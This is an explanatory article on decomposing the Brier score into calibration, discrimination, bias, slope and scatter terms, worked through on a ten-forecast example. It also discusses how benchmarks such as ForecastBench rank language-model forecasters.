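# The covariance decomposition of the Brier score and its use in evaluating language models

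## What does the Brier score measure, and what does a single score hide?

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a set of probability forecasts. It is the average of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. The meteorologist Glenn W. Brier proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. Forecasting tournaments later adopted it, and researchers now also use it to grade large language models (LLMs). A single score per forecaster is convenient for ranking but much less useful for finding out what a forecaster is doing wrong. The meteorologist Allan Murphy and the psychologist J. Frank Yates each found a way to split the score into parts. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes both splits as popular measures of calibration and discrimination. Yates's version is called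 the covariance decomposition.

### Forecasts and outcomes

A probability forecast, F, is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an event is. For example, a 70% chance of rain tomorrow is F = 0.7. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Coding outcomes as numbers lets us average them. The average of Y over a set of questions is the share of questions on which the event occurred, which is called the base rate. If it rains on four days out of ten, the base rate is 0.4.

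A single forecast is hard to fault, because a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain may have judged the odds well even if the day stays dry. Over many forecasts, we can assess two qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Discrimination is the ability to give different forecasts to events that occur and events that do not.

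A forecaster can be well calibrated without discriminating between outcomes, and vice versa. In a town where it rains on 40% of days, a person who forecasts a 40% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A person who says 60% before every wet day and 50% before every dry day separates wet days from dry ones perfectly but is badly calibrated.

### The score, and why it rewards honesty

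For N questions the Brier score is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (F − Y)²

where Σ means "add up over all questions". A forecast of 0.7 costs (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event occurs and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer every time scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's own formula adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it gives exactly twice these values.)

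The squaring matters because it makes the score proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 0.7 and is wondering what to announce. If the announcement is q, the expected cost is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q²

An honest 0.7 gives 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 gives 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25, and retreating to 0.5 also gives 0.25. The same holds for any belief p, because the expected cost rearranges to

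p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot change the last term. The first term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimizes the expected score. This makes the Brier score strictly proper.

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the more obvious measure, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, lacks this property. If a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.7 and forecasts q, the expected distance is 0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. A forecaster graded on distance should therefore forecast 1 for any event they think is more likely than not.

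Properness is only a statement about incentives. It guarantees nothing about how good the forecaster's beliefs were in the first place.

### Ten forecasts and a forecaster who knows nothing

The following ten forecasts are small enough to check by hand, and all the later calculations return to them.

| Forecast | Number of questions | Events that occurred | Observed frequency | Squared errors, added up |
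|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 2 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 1 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 1 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.76 |

The squared errors sum to 2.47, so the Brier score, their mean, is 0.247. Four of the ten events occurred, a base rate of 0.4. The mean forecast is 0.53, so the forecasts were too high by 0.13 on average.

A score of 0.247 is poor, barely better than forecasting 50% for every event. The forecasts still contain information, since events given a 90% chance happened two thirds of the time and events given a 20% chance happened only a quarter of the time. The score is poor mostly because the stated probabilities don't match how often the events happened. The 90% forecasts were too high, as were the 60% forecasts, which came true only a third of the time.

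Now take a second forecaster, who gives the same probability c to all ten questions without reading them. Four events cost (1 − c)² each and six non-events cost c² each, so the score is

0.4 × (1 − c)² + 0.6 × c² = (c − 0.4)² + 0.24

This is the same algebra as in the honesty calculation, with the base rate in place of the belief. Setting the score equal to 0.247 gives (c − 0.4)² = 0.007, so c is about 0.484. A forecaster who says 48.4% all ten times therefore gets the same Brier score as the forecaster in the table.

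The constant forecaster gives every question the same probability, 48.4%, which is off by only about 8 percentage points. The forecaster in the table is off by 23 points at 0.9 and by 27 at 0.6, but it does distinguish between questions. This difference matters a good deal to anyone who has to act on the forecasts. With a long enough record, a user could learn to read this forecaster's 90% as "about two in three" and make better decisions. A similar correction to the constant forecaster wouldn't help the user tell the questions apart, because all ten forecasts are the same.

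A constant forecast of 0.4, the base rate, would have scored 0.24 and beaten both. Nobody could have known the exact base rate beforehand, but a rough estimate would have been enough, because any constant between about 0.32 and 0.48 beats the forecasts in the table.

### Variance and covariance

Splitting the score needs two more tools, and both are averages. The variance of a quantity measures how much it spreads around its own mean. Take each value's distance from the mean, square it, and average the squares. Writing F̄ for the mean forecast and Ȳ for the base rate,

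Var(F) = (1/N) × Σ (F − F̄)²

In the example, each forecast lies 0.37 above, 0.07 above or 0.33 below the mean of 0.53, and the variance is 0.0861. For the parts of the decompositions to add up exactly to the score, the variance must be calculated by dividing by N, rather than by N − 1 as textbooks often do when estimating a variance from a sample.

For outcomes the formula becomes very simple. Because Y is only ever 0 or 1, its variance is the base rate times one minus the base rate:

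V = Ȳ × (1 − Ȳ)

With a base rate of 0.4, V is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which also appeared in the constant forecaster's score. V is largest, at 0.25, when events occur half the time, and it shrinks towards zero as they become very rare or very common. It depends only on the questions, so the forecaster cannot change it.

Covariance measures whether two quantities move together. For each question, multiply the forecast's distance from its mean by the outcome's distance from its mean, and average the products:

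Cov(F, Y) = (1/N) × Σ (F − F̄)(Y − Ȳ)

A product is positive when the forecast is higher than usual and the event occurs, or when the forecast is lower than usual and the event does not occur. It is negative when the forecast is higher than usual and the event does not occur, or lower than usual and the event does. If high forecasts tend to go with events, the positive products outweigh the negative ones and the covariance is positive. A quicker way to compute the covariance is to take the mean of F × Y and subtract the product of the two means. In the example, that is 0.26 − 0.53 × 0.4 = 0.048.

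A perfect forecaster, whose F always equals Y, would have a covariance of 0.24, the full outcome variance. The constant forecaster's covariance is zero because its forecast never varies. Covariance therefore distinguishes the two forecasters who tie at 0.247.

### Ranking LLM forecasters by one number

The best-known ranking of LLM forecasters, ForecastBench, nonetheless sorts them by a single figure derived from the Brier score. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the benchmark and compares LLMs with superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the models receive 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks about events that have not happened yet. Half come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and a program generates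 the other half from data series such as inflation figures or counts of riots. The two halves carry equal weight.

ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for difficulty because forecasters enter at different times and answer different questions, so a raw score would favour those who got easier ones. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reconstructs the adjustment for market questions from the benchmark's code. The program first subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions and the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. The program then adds the market's average score over the whole pool of questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, giving an adjusted score of 0.0596.

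In March 2026 the leaderboard switched from Brier scores to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas and colleagues define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

They objected to the original score because people have no intuition for squared probabilities. On the new scale, perfect forecasts score 100%, a constant forecast of 50% scores 50%, and forecasts that are completely certain and always wrong score 0%. The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.0596 becomes 75.6%.

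The change has a small theoretical drawback, because the Index is not strictly proper. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that it was, but withdrew the claim on March 5 after readers objected. On a single question, the Index is equivalent to scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. This distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows. In their simulation with ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best forecast to report was already very close to 70%. And because ForecastBench takes the square root only after averaging, the Index ranks forecasters in the same order as the adjusted Brier score.

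The Index gives no more information than the Brier score. The ten forecasts in the example have an Index of 50.3%, and so does a constant forecast of 48.4%. Kučinskas and colleagues warn against reading the Index as the percentage of correct answers. In their example, someone who says 51% before every event that happens and 49% before every event that does not gets an Index of only 51%, even though the forecasts perfectly separate the two groups. A constant forecast of 40% on the ten example questions also gets 51%.

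The best LLM systems have caught up with the superforecasters, or very nearly. When the Index was new, the superforecasters led by 70.6% to 67.9%. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) reports that in early July 2026 the superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first, at 69.3%, and the company's own model ranked fourth, at 67.7%. Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish the superforecasters from the best systems, which came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. By August 11, Cassi's system led the superforecasters on market questions by 76.6% to 75.6%.

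The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, and Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the models are being compared with forecasts from a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for the autumn of 2026. Other evidence is consistent with the leaderboard, however. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts specialised AI forecasters level with or ahead of the best humans on traditional questions, and general models about six months behind. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals with fresh forecasts on the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from significant (p = 0.935). Metaculus also ranks models by a single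 number, based on logarithmic scores.

A model could rank well on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the market prices in its prompt. In the October 2025 results, GPT-4.5 led all LLMs on these questions. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given and repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus calculated that a program that only repeats the price it is shown would have had an Index of 70.9% on market questions in August 2026, better than roughly three quarters of the leaderboard.

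A forecaster's Index can also change when their forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters' Index on market questions fell from 80.3% in April to 75.6% in August, although their forecasts had been fixed for two years. The pool of questions had become harder, so the average that the program adds back had risen by more than a third.

Dominus also compared runs of the benchmark's own baseline models with and without the market price. Their median Index on market questions was 68.1% with the price and 51.5% without it, about what a constant forecast of 50% would score. Models could score 51.5% because they have almost no useful information about the questions and their forecasts stay near 50%. They could also get that score if their forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones fairly well but are far too extreme, like those of the forecaster in the table. The first kind of model needs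 better information, while the second could improve a good deal just by making its forecasts less extreme.

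## How does Murphy's decomposition separate calibration from discrimination?

Murphy's decomposition groups questions that received the same forecast. Its calibration term compares each group's forecast with the group's observed frequency, and its discrimination term compares those frequencies with the base rate.

### Sanders's two terms

In *External Correspondence*, Yates (1982) credits the meteorologist Frederick Sanders with the first decomposition of this kind, in 1963. Let nₖ be the number of questions in group k, Fₖ the forecast they all received, and Ȳₖ the share of them in which the event occurred. For the 90% forecasts in the example, nₖ is 3, Fₖ is 0.9 and Ȳₖ is 2/3.

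Split the error on each question into two pieces:

Fₖ − Y = (Fₖ − Ȳₖ) + (Ȳₖ − Y)

Squaring gives

(Fₖ − Ȳₖ)² + 2(Fₖ − Ȳₖ)(Ȳₖ − Y) + (Ȳₖ − Y)²

Now average over the group. The first term is the same for every question. The middle term averages to zero, because Ȳₖ is the group's own mean and distances from a mean cancel out. The last term becomes the variance of the outcomes inside the group, which for outcomes of 0 and 1 is Ȳₖ(1 − Ȳₖ). Therefore

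mean squared error in group k = (Fₖ − Ȳₖ)² + Ȳₖ(1 − Ȳₖ)

This is the constant forecaster's formula again, since inside a group every question has the same forecast. For the 90% forecasts it gives 0.0544 + 0.2222 = 0.2767 per question, or 0.83 for all three, as before. Weighting each group by its size gives Sanders's decomposition:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(Fₖ − Ȳₖ)² + (1/N) × Σ nₖȲₖ(1 − Ȳₖ)

The first sum is reliability, which measures calibration error, so lower is better. The second is the outcome variance that remains within the groups. The forecaster influences this sum, even though it contains no forecasts, by deciding which questions are grouped together. It falls to zero if every group consists only of events or only of non-events.

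Sanders called the second sum "resolution", and Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, calls it "sharpness". Murphy's resolution is a different quantity, for which a higher value is better.

### Murphy's three terms

The variance within groups still mixes the forecaster's skill at sorting with the difficulty of the questions. To separate them, apply the group formula to someone who forecasts the base rate Ȳ every time. This person's mean squared error in group k is (Ȳ − Ȳₖ)² + Ȳₖ(1 − Ȳₖ), and over all questions it must average to V, the outcome variance. So

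V = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(Ȳₖ − Ȳ)² + (1/N) × Σ nₖȲₖ(1 − Ȳₖ)

The first sum on the right is Murphy's resolution. The variance within groups is therefore V minus resolution, and putting this into Sanders's formula gives Murphy's version of 1973:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

where uncertainty is Murphy's name for V. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) extends the result to classifiers with many labels and relies on the same cancellation, used twice. For the ten forecasts the pieces are as follows.

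| Forecast | Questions | Observed frequency | Squared gap to forecast | Variance within group | Squared gap to base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.0544 | 0.2222 | 0.0711 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.0711 | 0.2222 | 0.0044 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.0025 | 0.1875 | 0.0225 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.0387 | 0.2083 | 0.0317 |

Sanders's two terms give 0.0387 + 0.2083 = 0.247, and Murphy's three give 0.24 + 0.0387 − 0.0317 = 0.247. The forecaster who says 48.4% every time also scores 0.247, but with a reliability of 0.007 rather than 0.0387 and a resolution of zero rather than 0.0317. Resolution is zero because this forecaster has only one group, and that group's frequency is the base rate.

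A forecaster beats the base rate only if resolution exceeds reliability. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) applies Murphy's decomposition to forecasts by six older Claude and Qwen models on 3,000 Polymarket questions. On questions that resolved after June 2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, against about 0.216 for a constant forecast of the base rate, so their resolution exceeded their reliability by 0.024 to 0.033. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, reliability exceeded resolution by 0.018.

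Subtracting uncertainty from the Brier score also makes scores on different questions easier to compare. Yates imagines two diagnosticians, A with a Brier score of 0.13 and B with 0.23. Only 10% of A's patients had the disease, compared with 45% of B's, so uncertainty was 0.09 for A and 0.2475 for B. A therefore did 0.04 worse than if they had always forecast their patients' base rate, while B did 0.0175 better, even though A had the better Brier score.

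### What recalibration can fix

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, offers a more practical way to read the same terms by comparing the forecasts with a recalibrated set, in which each group's observed frequency replaces its forecast. In the example, 0.9 becomes 0.667, 0.6 becomes 0.333 and 0.2 becomes 0.25. The recalibrated forecasts have a Brier score of 0.2083. Reliability is the amount by which recalibrating lowers the score, 0.247 − 0.2083. Resolution is the difference between the score from always forecasting the base rate and the recalibrated score, 0.24 − 0.2083.

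Recalibration doesn't change resolution as long as different forecasts stay different. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example where recalibration can't improve the score. Half the cases have a 90% chance of the event and half have a 10% chance, but the model assigns 50% to all of them. The model is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, while forecasting each group's true probability would score 0.09. The difference of 0.16 comes from the information lost by giving both groups the same forecast.

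### What earns resolution

The formula for resolution does not include the forecast Fₖ. Forecasts only act as labels that determine which questions are grouped together, and resolution depends on how much the outcome frequencies differ between groups. Yates describes a stock analyst who forecasts 0, 0.2, 0.4 and other even tenths on occasions when the Dow Jones average goes on to rise, and odd tenths on all others. The analyst has perfect resolution because the average always rises in some groups and never in the rest, even though the forecasts make no sense as probabilities.

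Resolution stays the same even if high and low forecasts are swapped. Suppose the forecaster in the example had said 0.2 wherever it said 0.9, and 0.9 wherever it said 0.2. Resolution would still be 0.0317, since the groups are the same, but reliability would rise from 0.0387 to 0.2557 and the Brier score would rise to 0.464. The covariance, which Yates's version uses, would turn negative. High resolution therefore indicates that the forecasts contain useful information, but a user who takes them at face value may still be badly misled.

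### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots each group as a point, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. The example gives three points, at (0.2, 0.25), (0.6, 0.33) and (0.9, 0.67).

On a reliability diagram, the observed frequency equals the forecast along the diagonal, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points all lie there. The points of a forecaster with no discrimination lie on the horizontal line at the base rate, here 0.4. Reliability is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, and resolution is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the horizontal line. Both averages weight each point by its number of questions.

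In the example, the points at 0.6 and 0.9 lie well below the diagonal because those forecasts are too high, and the point at 0.2 lies slightly above it. The points rise from left to right, but less steeply than the diagonal.

On the diagram, a group improves on the base rate if its point is closer to the diagonal than to the horizontal line. The 0.9 group is slightly closer to the diagonal (0.23 versus 0.27), and the 0.2 group is much closer. The 0.6 group is 0.27 from the diagonal and 0.07 from the horizontal line. Its three forecasts are the reason the forecaster scores worse than the base rate overall. If they had been 0.4, the Brier score would have been 0.227.

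With perfect resolution, every point would be at a height of 0 or 1, which real forecasters rarely come close to achieving. Yates reproduces a diagram from Murphy and Winkler's 1977 study of weather forecasters in Chicago. It shows that one forecaster's predictions of rain 12 hours ahead were much closer to perfect calibration than to perfect resolution.

### When the forecasts take many values

The grouping works well in the example because there are only three different forecasts. But an LLM may give 0.62 to one question and 0.63 to the next. If no two forecasts are the same, every group contains one question and every observed frequency is 0 or 1.

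If the forecaster had answered 0.901, 0.902 and 0.903 instead of 0.9 three times, and had varied the other forecasts in the same way, the Brier score would hardly change. But resolution would rise from 0.0317 to its maximum of 0.24, and reliability would rise to about 0.247. The terms would still add up to the Brier score, but they would be useless for measuring calibration and discrimination. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, show the same failure with rainfall forecasts for Frankfurt Airport. They use a related score for forecasts of quantities, and the decomposition attributes the whole score of 0.75 to miscalibration.

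The usual answer is to put similar forecasts into a bin, for example everything from 0.5 to 1, and to use the bin's average forecast in place of Fₖ. This creates a new problem, because the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, worked out what is missing. Forecasts now vary inside a group, so the variance of the error F − Y inside a bin includes the variance of the forecasts and their covariance with the outcomes. With F̄ₖ for the average forecast in bin k, the extra terms are

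within-bin variance = (1/N) × Σ (F − F̄ₖ)²

within-bin covariance = (2/N) × Σ (F − F̄ₖ)(Y − Ȳₖ)

where both sums run over all questions and k is the bin that the question falls in. The full formula is

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance

Merging the 0.6 and 0.9 forecasts gives one bin of six questions, with an average forecast of 0.75 and an observed frequency of 0.5. Reliability becomes 0.0385 and resolution 0.015, so the three usual terms add up to 0.2635, which is too high. Adding the within-bin variance of 0.0135 and subtracting the within-bin covariance of 0.03 brings the total back to 0.247. In Stephenson and colleagues' example of 4,928 forecasts of Pacific sea surface temperature, the three-term sum was up to 25% too high with few bins.

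Researchers disagree on where to put the extra terms. Stephenson and colleagues add them to resolution, because relabelling the forecasts cannot easily remove them. In the merged example, this gives a resolution of 0.0315, almost the unbinned value. Siegert defines reliability as the gain from recalibration, which puts the extra terms in reliability instead. Reliability then drops to 0.022, and resolution stays at 0.015. Comparing published components therefore requires knowing which convention each paper uses. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses bin averages in the three-term formula, which is only guaranteed to be exact when all forecasts within a bin are equal.

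### Why small groups look badly calibrated

Even without binning, the estimates are biased when groups are small. Three questions with a forecast of 60% can only produce a frequency of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the frequency can't match the forecast. If each event really had a 60% chance, the squared gap between forecast and frequency would average 0.6 × 0.4 / 3 = 0.08, which is more than the 0.0711 in the example. The same calculation for all three groups gives an expected reliability of 0.049 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes these ten forecasts. The forecaster in the example has a lower value, 0.0387, so the ten questions illustrate the calculation but don't provide evidence of miscalibration.

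Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, find that the standard method overestimates reliability and underestimates uncertainty, while the error in resolution can go either way. They also prove that no decomposition can remove the bias completely. Their correction, which Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, writes out, estimates the noise in the group frequencies as

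C = (1/N) × Σ nₖȲₖ(1 − Ȳₖ) / (nₖ − 1)

leaving out groups with a single question. It subtracts C from both reliability and resolution, and then adds V/(N − 1) to both resolution and uncertainty. The total does not change.

For the ten forecasts, C is 0.0917. Corrected reliability is −0.053, corrected resolution is −0.033 and corrected uncertainty is 0.267. These still combine to give 0.247, but none is a possible true value, since squared gaps can't be negative and the variance of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.25. Further adjustments prevent impossible values, but they can't replace the missing data.

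The correction can matter in large samples too. Siegert examined ten years of daily forecasts of whether the temperature in Dresden would be unusually high. The correction barely changed resolution, from 0.0542 to 0.0537, but cut reliability from 0.0009 to 0.0004. When a forecaster is nearly calibrated, much of the measured calibration error can be noise.

Bröcker (2012), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, warns that the same noise makes recalibration look more effective than it is. The recalibrated score of 0.2083 comes from replacing forecasts with frequencies from the same questions being scored. The gain would probably be smaller on new questions, which is why Charpentier and Fernandes Machado advise learning the recalibration from separate data.

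### Isotonic regression instead of fixed bins

Results can also depend heavily on where the bins begin and end. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) drew reliability diagrams for 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equally wide bins. The three diagrams looked drastically different.

One proposed method is isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. It sorts the forecasts and starts with a separate group for each value. Whenever a group has a lower observed frequency than the group before it, the procedure merges the two and uses their combined frequency. It repeats this until the frequencies never fall. The data determine the bins, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a bin width.

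A worked table in Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* includes a case where the higher forecast has the lower observed frequency. Events with a forecast of 0 occurred 2 times out of 8, or 25%, and events with a forecast of 0.25 occurred 3 times out of 16, or 19%. Isotonic regression would treat this reversal as noise and merge the two groups, giving both a frequency of 5 out of 24, or 21%. In the ten forecasts, the frequencies already rise from 0.25 to 0.33 to 0.67, so no groups merge and Murphy's terms stay the same.

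After fitting the curve, Dimitriadis and colleagues calculate the components from the recalibrated forecasts, as Siegert does. The terms add up exactly and are never negative. The fit still uses the same outcomes as the score, however, so small samples remain a problem. Their results for Niamey, where uncertainty was 0.244, include these three systems:

| Forecasting system | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
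|---|---|---|---|
| European weather centre's ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| The same ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Purely statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The uncorrected ensemble scored worse than a constant forecast of the base rate. It still discriminated better than the corrected ensemble, which scored better overall only because it was better calibrated. The statistical model was about as well calibrated as the corrected ensemble, so it outscored that ensemble almost entirely through better discrimination.

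Requiring the curve to rise also changes the result when forecasts rank the questions backward. If the forecaster in the example swaps 0.9 and 0.2, the observed frequencies fall as the forecasts rise, and isotonic regression merges all ten questions into one group. Discrimination is then zero, while Murphy's resolution is still 0.0317.

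## How does Yates's decomposition separate bias, slope and scatter?

Murphy's decomposition groups questions by forecast, which becomes awkward when a forecaster uses many different values. Yates's covariance decomposition instead groups yes-or-no questions by outcome, so there are only two groups, the questions on which the event occurred and those on which it did not. The decomposition can be calculated from the base rate and the mean and variance of the forecasts in each group.

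### From the score to the covariance

The derivation starts with the error on a single question, F − Y. For any set of numbers, the mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean. The mean error is F̄ − Ȳ, which is the bias, so

Brier score = Var(F − Y) + bias²

Each error differs from the mean error by (F − F̄) − (Y − Ȳ). Squaring this and averaging over all questions gives Var(F) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(F, Y). Since Var(Y) is the outcome variance V,

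Brier score = V + Var(F) + bias² − 2Cov(F, Y)

For the ten forecasts, this is 0.24 + 0.0861 + 0.0169 − 0.096 = 0.247.

Yates presents this formula as a case of a well-known identity for the mean squared difference between two variables. The formula is more useful with the covariance and the forecast variance rewritten in terms of the two outcome groups.

### Slope, minimum variance and scatter

Let F̄₁ be the mean forecast on questions where the event occurred and F̄₀ the mean forecast on the rest. The slope is the difference between them, F̄₁ − F̄₀. In the example the groups look like this:

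| Outcome | Forecasts | Mean | Variance within group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event occurred (4 questions) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.0825 |
| Event did not occur (6 questions) | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.0725 |

The slope is 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20.

The covariance is the mean of F × Y minus the product of the two means. Because Y is zero whenever the event does not occur, the mean of F × Y is just ȲF̄₁. The overall mean forecast is ȲF̄₁ + (1 − Ȳ)F̄₀. Putting these together,

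Cov(F, Y) = ȲF̄₁ − Ȳ[ȲF̄₁ + (1 − Ȳ)F̄₀] = Ȳ(1 − Ȳ)(F̄₁ − F̄₀) = slope × V

In the example, multiplying the slope of 0.20 by the outcome variance of 0.24 gives the same covariance as before, 0.048. The outcome variance is constant for a fixed set of questions, so the covariance then depends only on the slope.

The variance of the forecasts splits in a similar way. Forecasts vary partly because the two groups have different means, and partly because forecasts differ within each group. The mean for events lies (1 − Ȳ) × slope above the overall mean, and the mean for non-events lies Ȳ × slope below it. Squaring these distances and weighting them by the size of the groups gives

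Ȳ(1 − Ȳ)² × slope² + (1 − Ȳ)Ȳ² × slope² = slope² × V

The minimum variance is the smallest variance that a forecaster with this slope can have, which is 0.04 × 0.24 = 0.0096 in the example. The rest of the variance is scatter, the average variance within the groups. Weighting the variances in the table by group size gives 0.4 × 0.0825 + 0.6 × 0.0725 = 0.0765. Minimum variance and scatter add up to the total variance of 0.0861.

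The full decomposition is therefore

Brier score = V + slope² × V + scatter + bias² − 2 × slope × V

or 0.24 + 0.0096 + 0.0765 + 0.0169 − 0.096 = 0.247. Three of the terms contain V, and together they form a square:

Brier score = V(1 − slope)² + scatter + bias²

In this shorter version, a forecaster's score starts at V, falls as the forecaster separates events from non-events, and rises with scatter and bias. For the forecaster in the example, 0.1536 of V remains after separation, scatter adds 0.0765, and bias adds 0.0169, for a total of 0.247. The forecaster who always says 48.4% has no slope and no scatter, so the score is the full 0.24 plus 0.007 for bias, which is also 0.247.

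### How Yates read the terms

Yates calls squared bias "reliability-in-the-large" because it compares forecasts with frequencies over the whole set of questions and ignores individual forecast values. A small bias can reflect good background knowledge. For example, most people have no idea how often personal loans go unpaid, but an experienced banker's default forecasts would probably average close to the true rate. A large bias may come from ignorance or from a habit of giving high or low numbers.

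Bias is the easiest fault to correct. Subtracting 0.13 from each of the ten forecasts removes it and lowers the score to 0.2301 without changing slope or scatter. Because the decomposition squares bias, an average error of 13 percentage points adds only 0.0169 to the score, although many users would consider forecasts that much too high a serious fault.

Yates treats the covariance as a measure of "the heart of forecasting skill". It shows how strongly a forecaster responds to signs of what will happen on a particular occasion, and whether the response is in the right direction. A negative slope means that forecasts were higher, on average, when the event did not occur than when it did.

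Medical statisticians call this quantity the "discrimination slope". *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias of some prediction model performance measures* describes it as the event's forecast minus the non-event's, averaged over every possible pair of one event and one non-event. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, with an average difference of 0.20. *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* notes that the "integrated discrimination improvement", a common measure of how much one risk model improves on another, is one model's slope minus the other's.

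The slope depends on how far apart the forecasts are, as well as on their order. The person who says 60% before every wet day and 50% before every dry day ranks the days perfectly but has a slope of only 0.10. Yates calls this perfect foresight with the wrong labels. These forecasts have no scatter, because every forecast within a group is the same.

Scatter, which Yates calls "excess" variance, is the variation in forecasts that does not help separate the two groups. Yates suggests reading it as a response to things unrelated to the event, although a forecaster could eliminate it only by giving a constant forecast or by knowing every outcome.

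A later experiment supports this reading in at least one setting. Yates, McDaniel and Brown (1991), in *Probabilistic Forecasts of Stock Prices and Earnings*, asked 14 undergraduates and 17 graduate students from finance courses to forecast the stock prices and earnings of 31 companies. For each company, the students divided 100% among six ranges of change. The graduates had taken more finance courses and tended to consult more sources, yet they forecast worse than the undergraduates. Both groups had slopes close to zero. For earnings forecasts, the graduates' median scatter was 0.230, compared with 0.149 for the undergraduates. The typical student in either group would have done better by giving all six ranges equal probability every time.

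Yates and colleagues think the graduates probably reacted to cues that seemed informative but were not. They could not rule out that the cues were informative and the graduates used them badly. The scatter term can't distinguish these explanations, because it only measures how much the forecasts varied.

### Why the decomposition needs no bins

Yates's decomposition groups the forecasts by outcome, so the number of different forecast values doesn't matter. Tiny changes to the ten forecasts pushed Murphy's resolution to its maximum, but the same changes move the slope and the scatter by a few thousandths at most.

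*More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (Foulley, 2021) tested a statistical model on 384 Champions League matches. The model produced 377 different sets of probabilities, so Murphy's decomposition needed bins, and the reliability of the home-win forecasts was 0.0030, 0.0035 or 0.0116 depending on how the bins were chosen. Yates's terms need no bins, so each has a single value. For home wins, the slope was 0.24, the scatter 0.0413 and the squared bias 0.0024. For draws, the slope was only about 0.02, which means that the model gave almost the same probability of a draw, on average, whether or not the match ended in one.

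Some statistics packages calculate both decompositions. The manual for Stata's *brier* command works through a pundit's forecasts of 20 basketball games, which have a Brier score of 0.1828. The command puts the forecasts into five groups to calculate Murphy's terms, and these add up to 0.1861. Yates's terms add up to 0.1828 exactly. (Anyone checking the manual by hand should know that its formula for the minimum variance is really the formula for scatter. The figures in the example are correct.)

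Sampling error remains even without bins. In the ten-question example, the mean forecast for events is the average of four forecasts. If the event given a 20% chance had not occurred, the slope would have been 0.39 rather than 0.20.

### The covariance graph

Yates plots the components on a covariance graph, which has outcomes on the horizontal axis and forecasts on the vertical axis. The points lie in two columns, at 0 for events that did not occur and at 1 for events that did. With many forecasts, each column becomes a histogram turned on its side.

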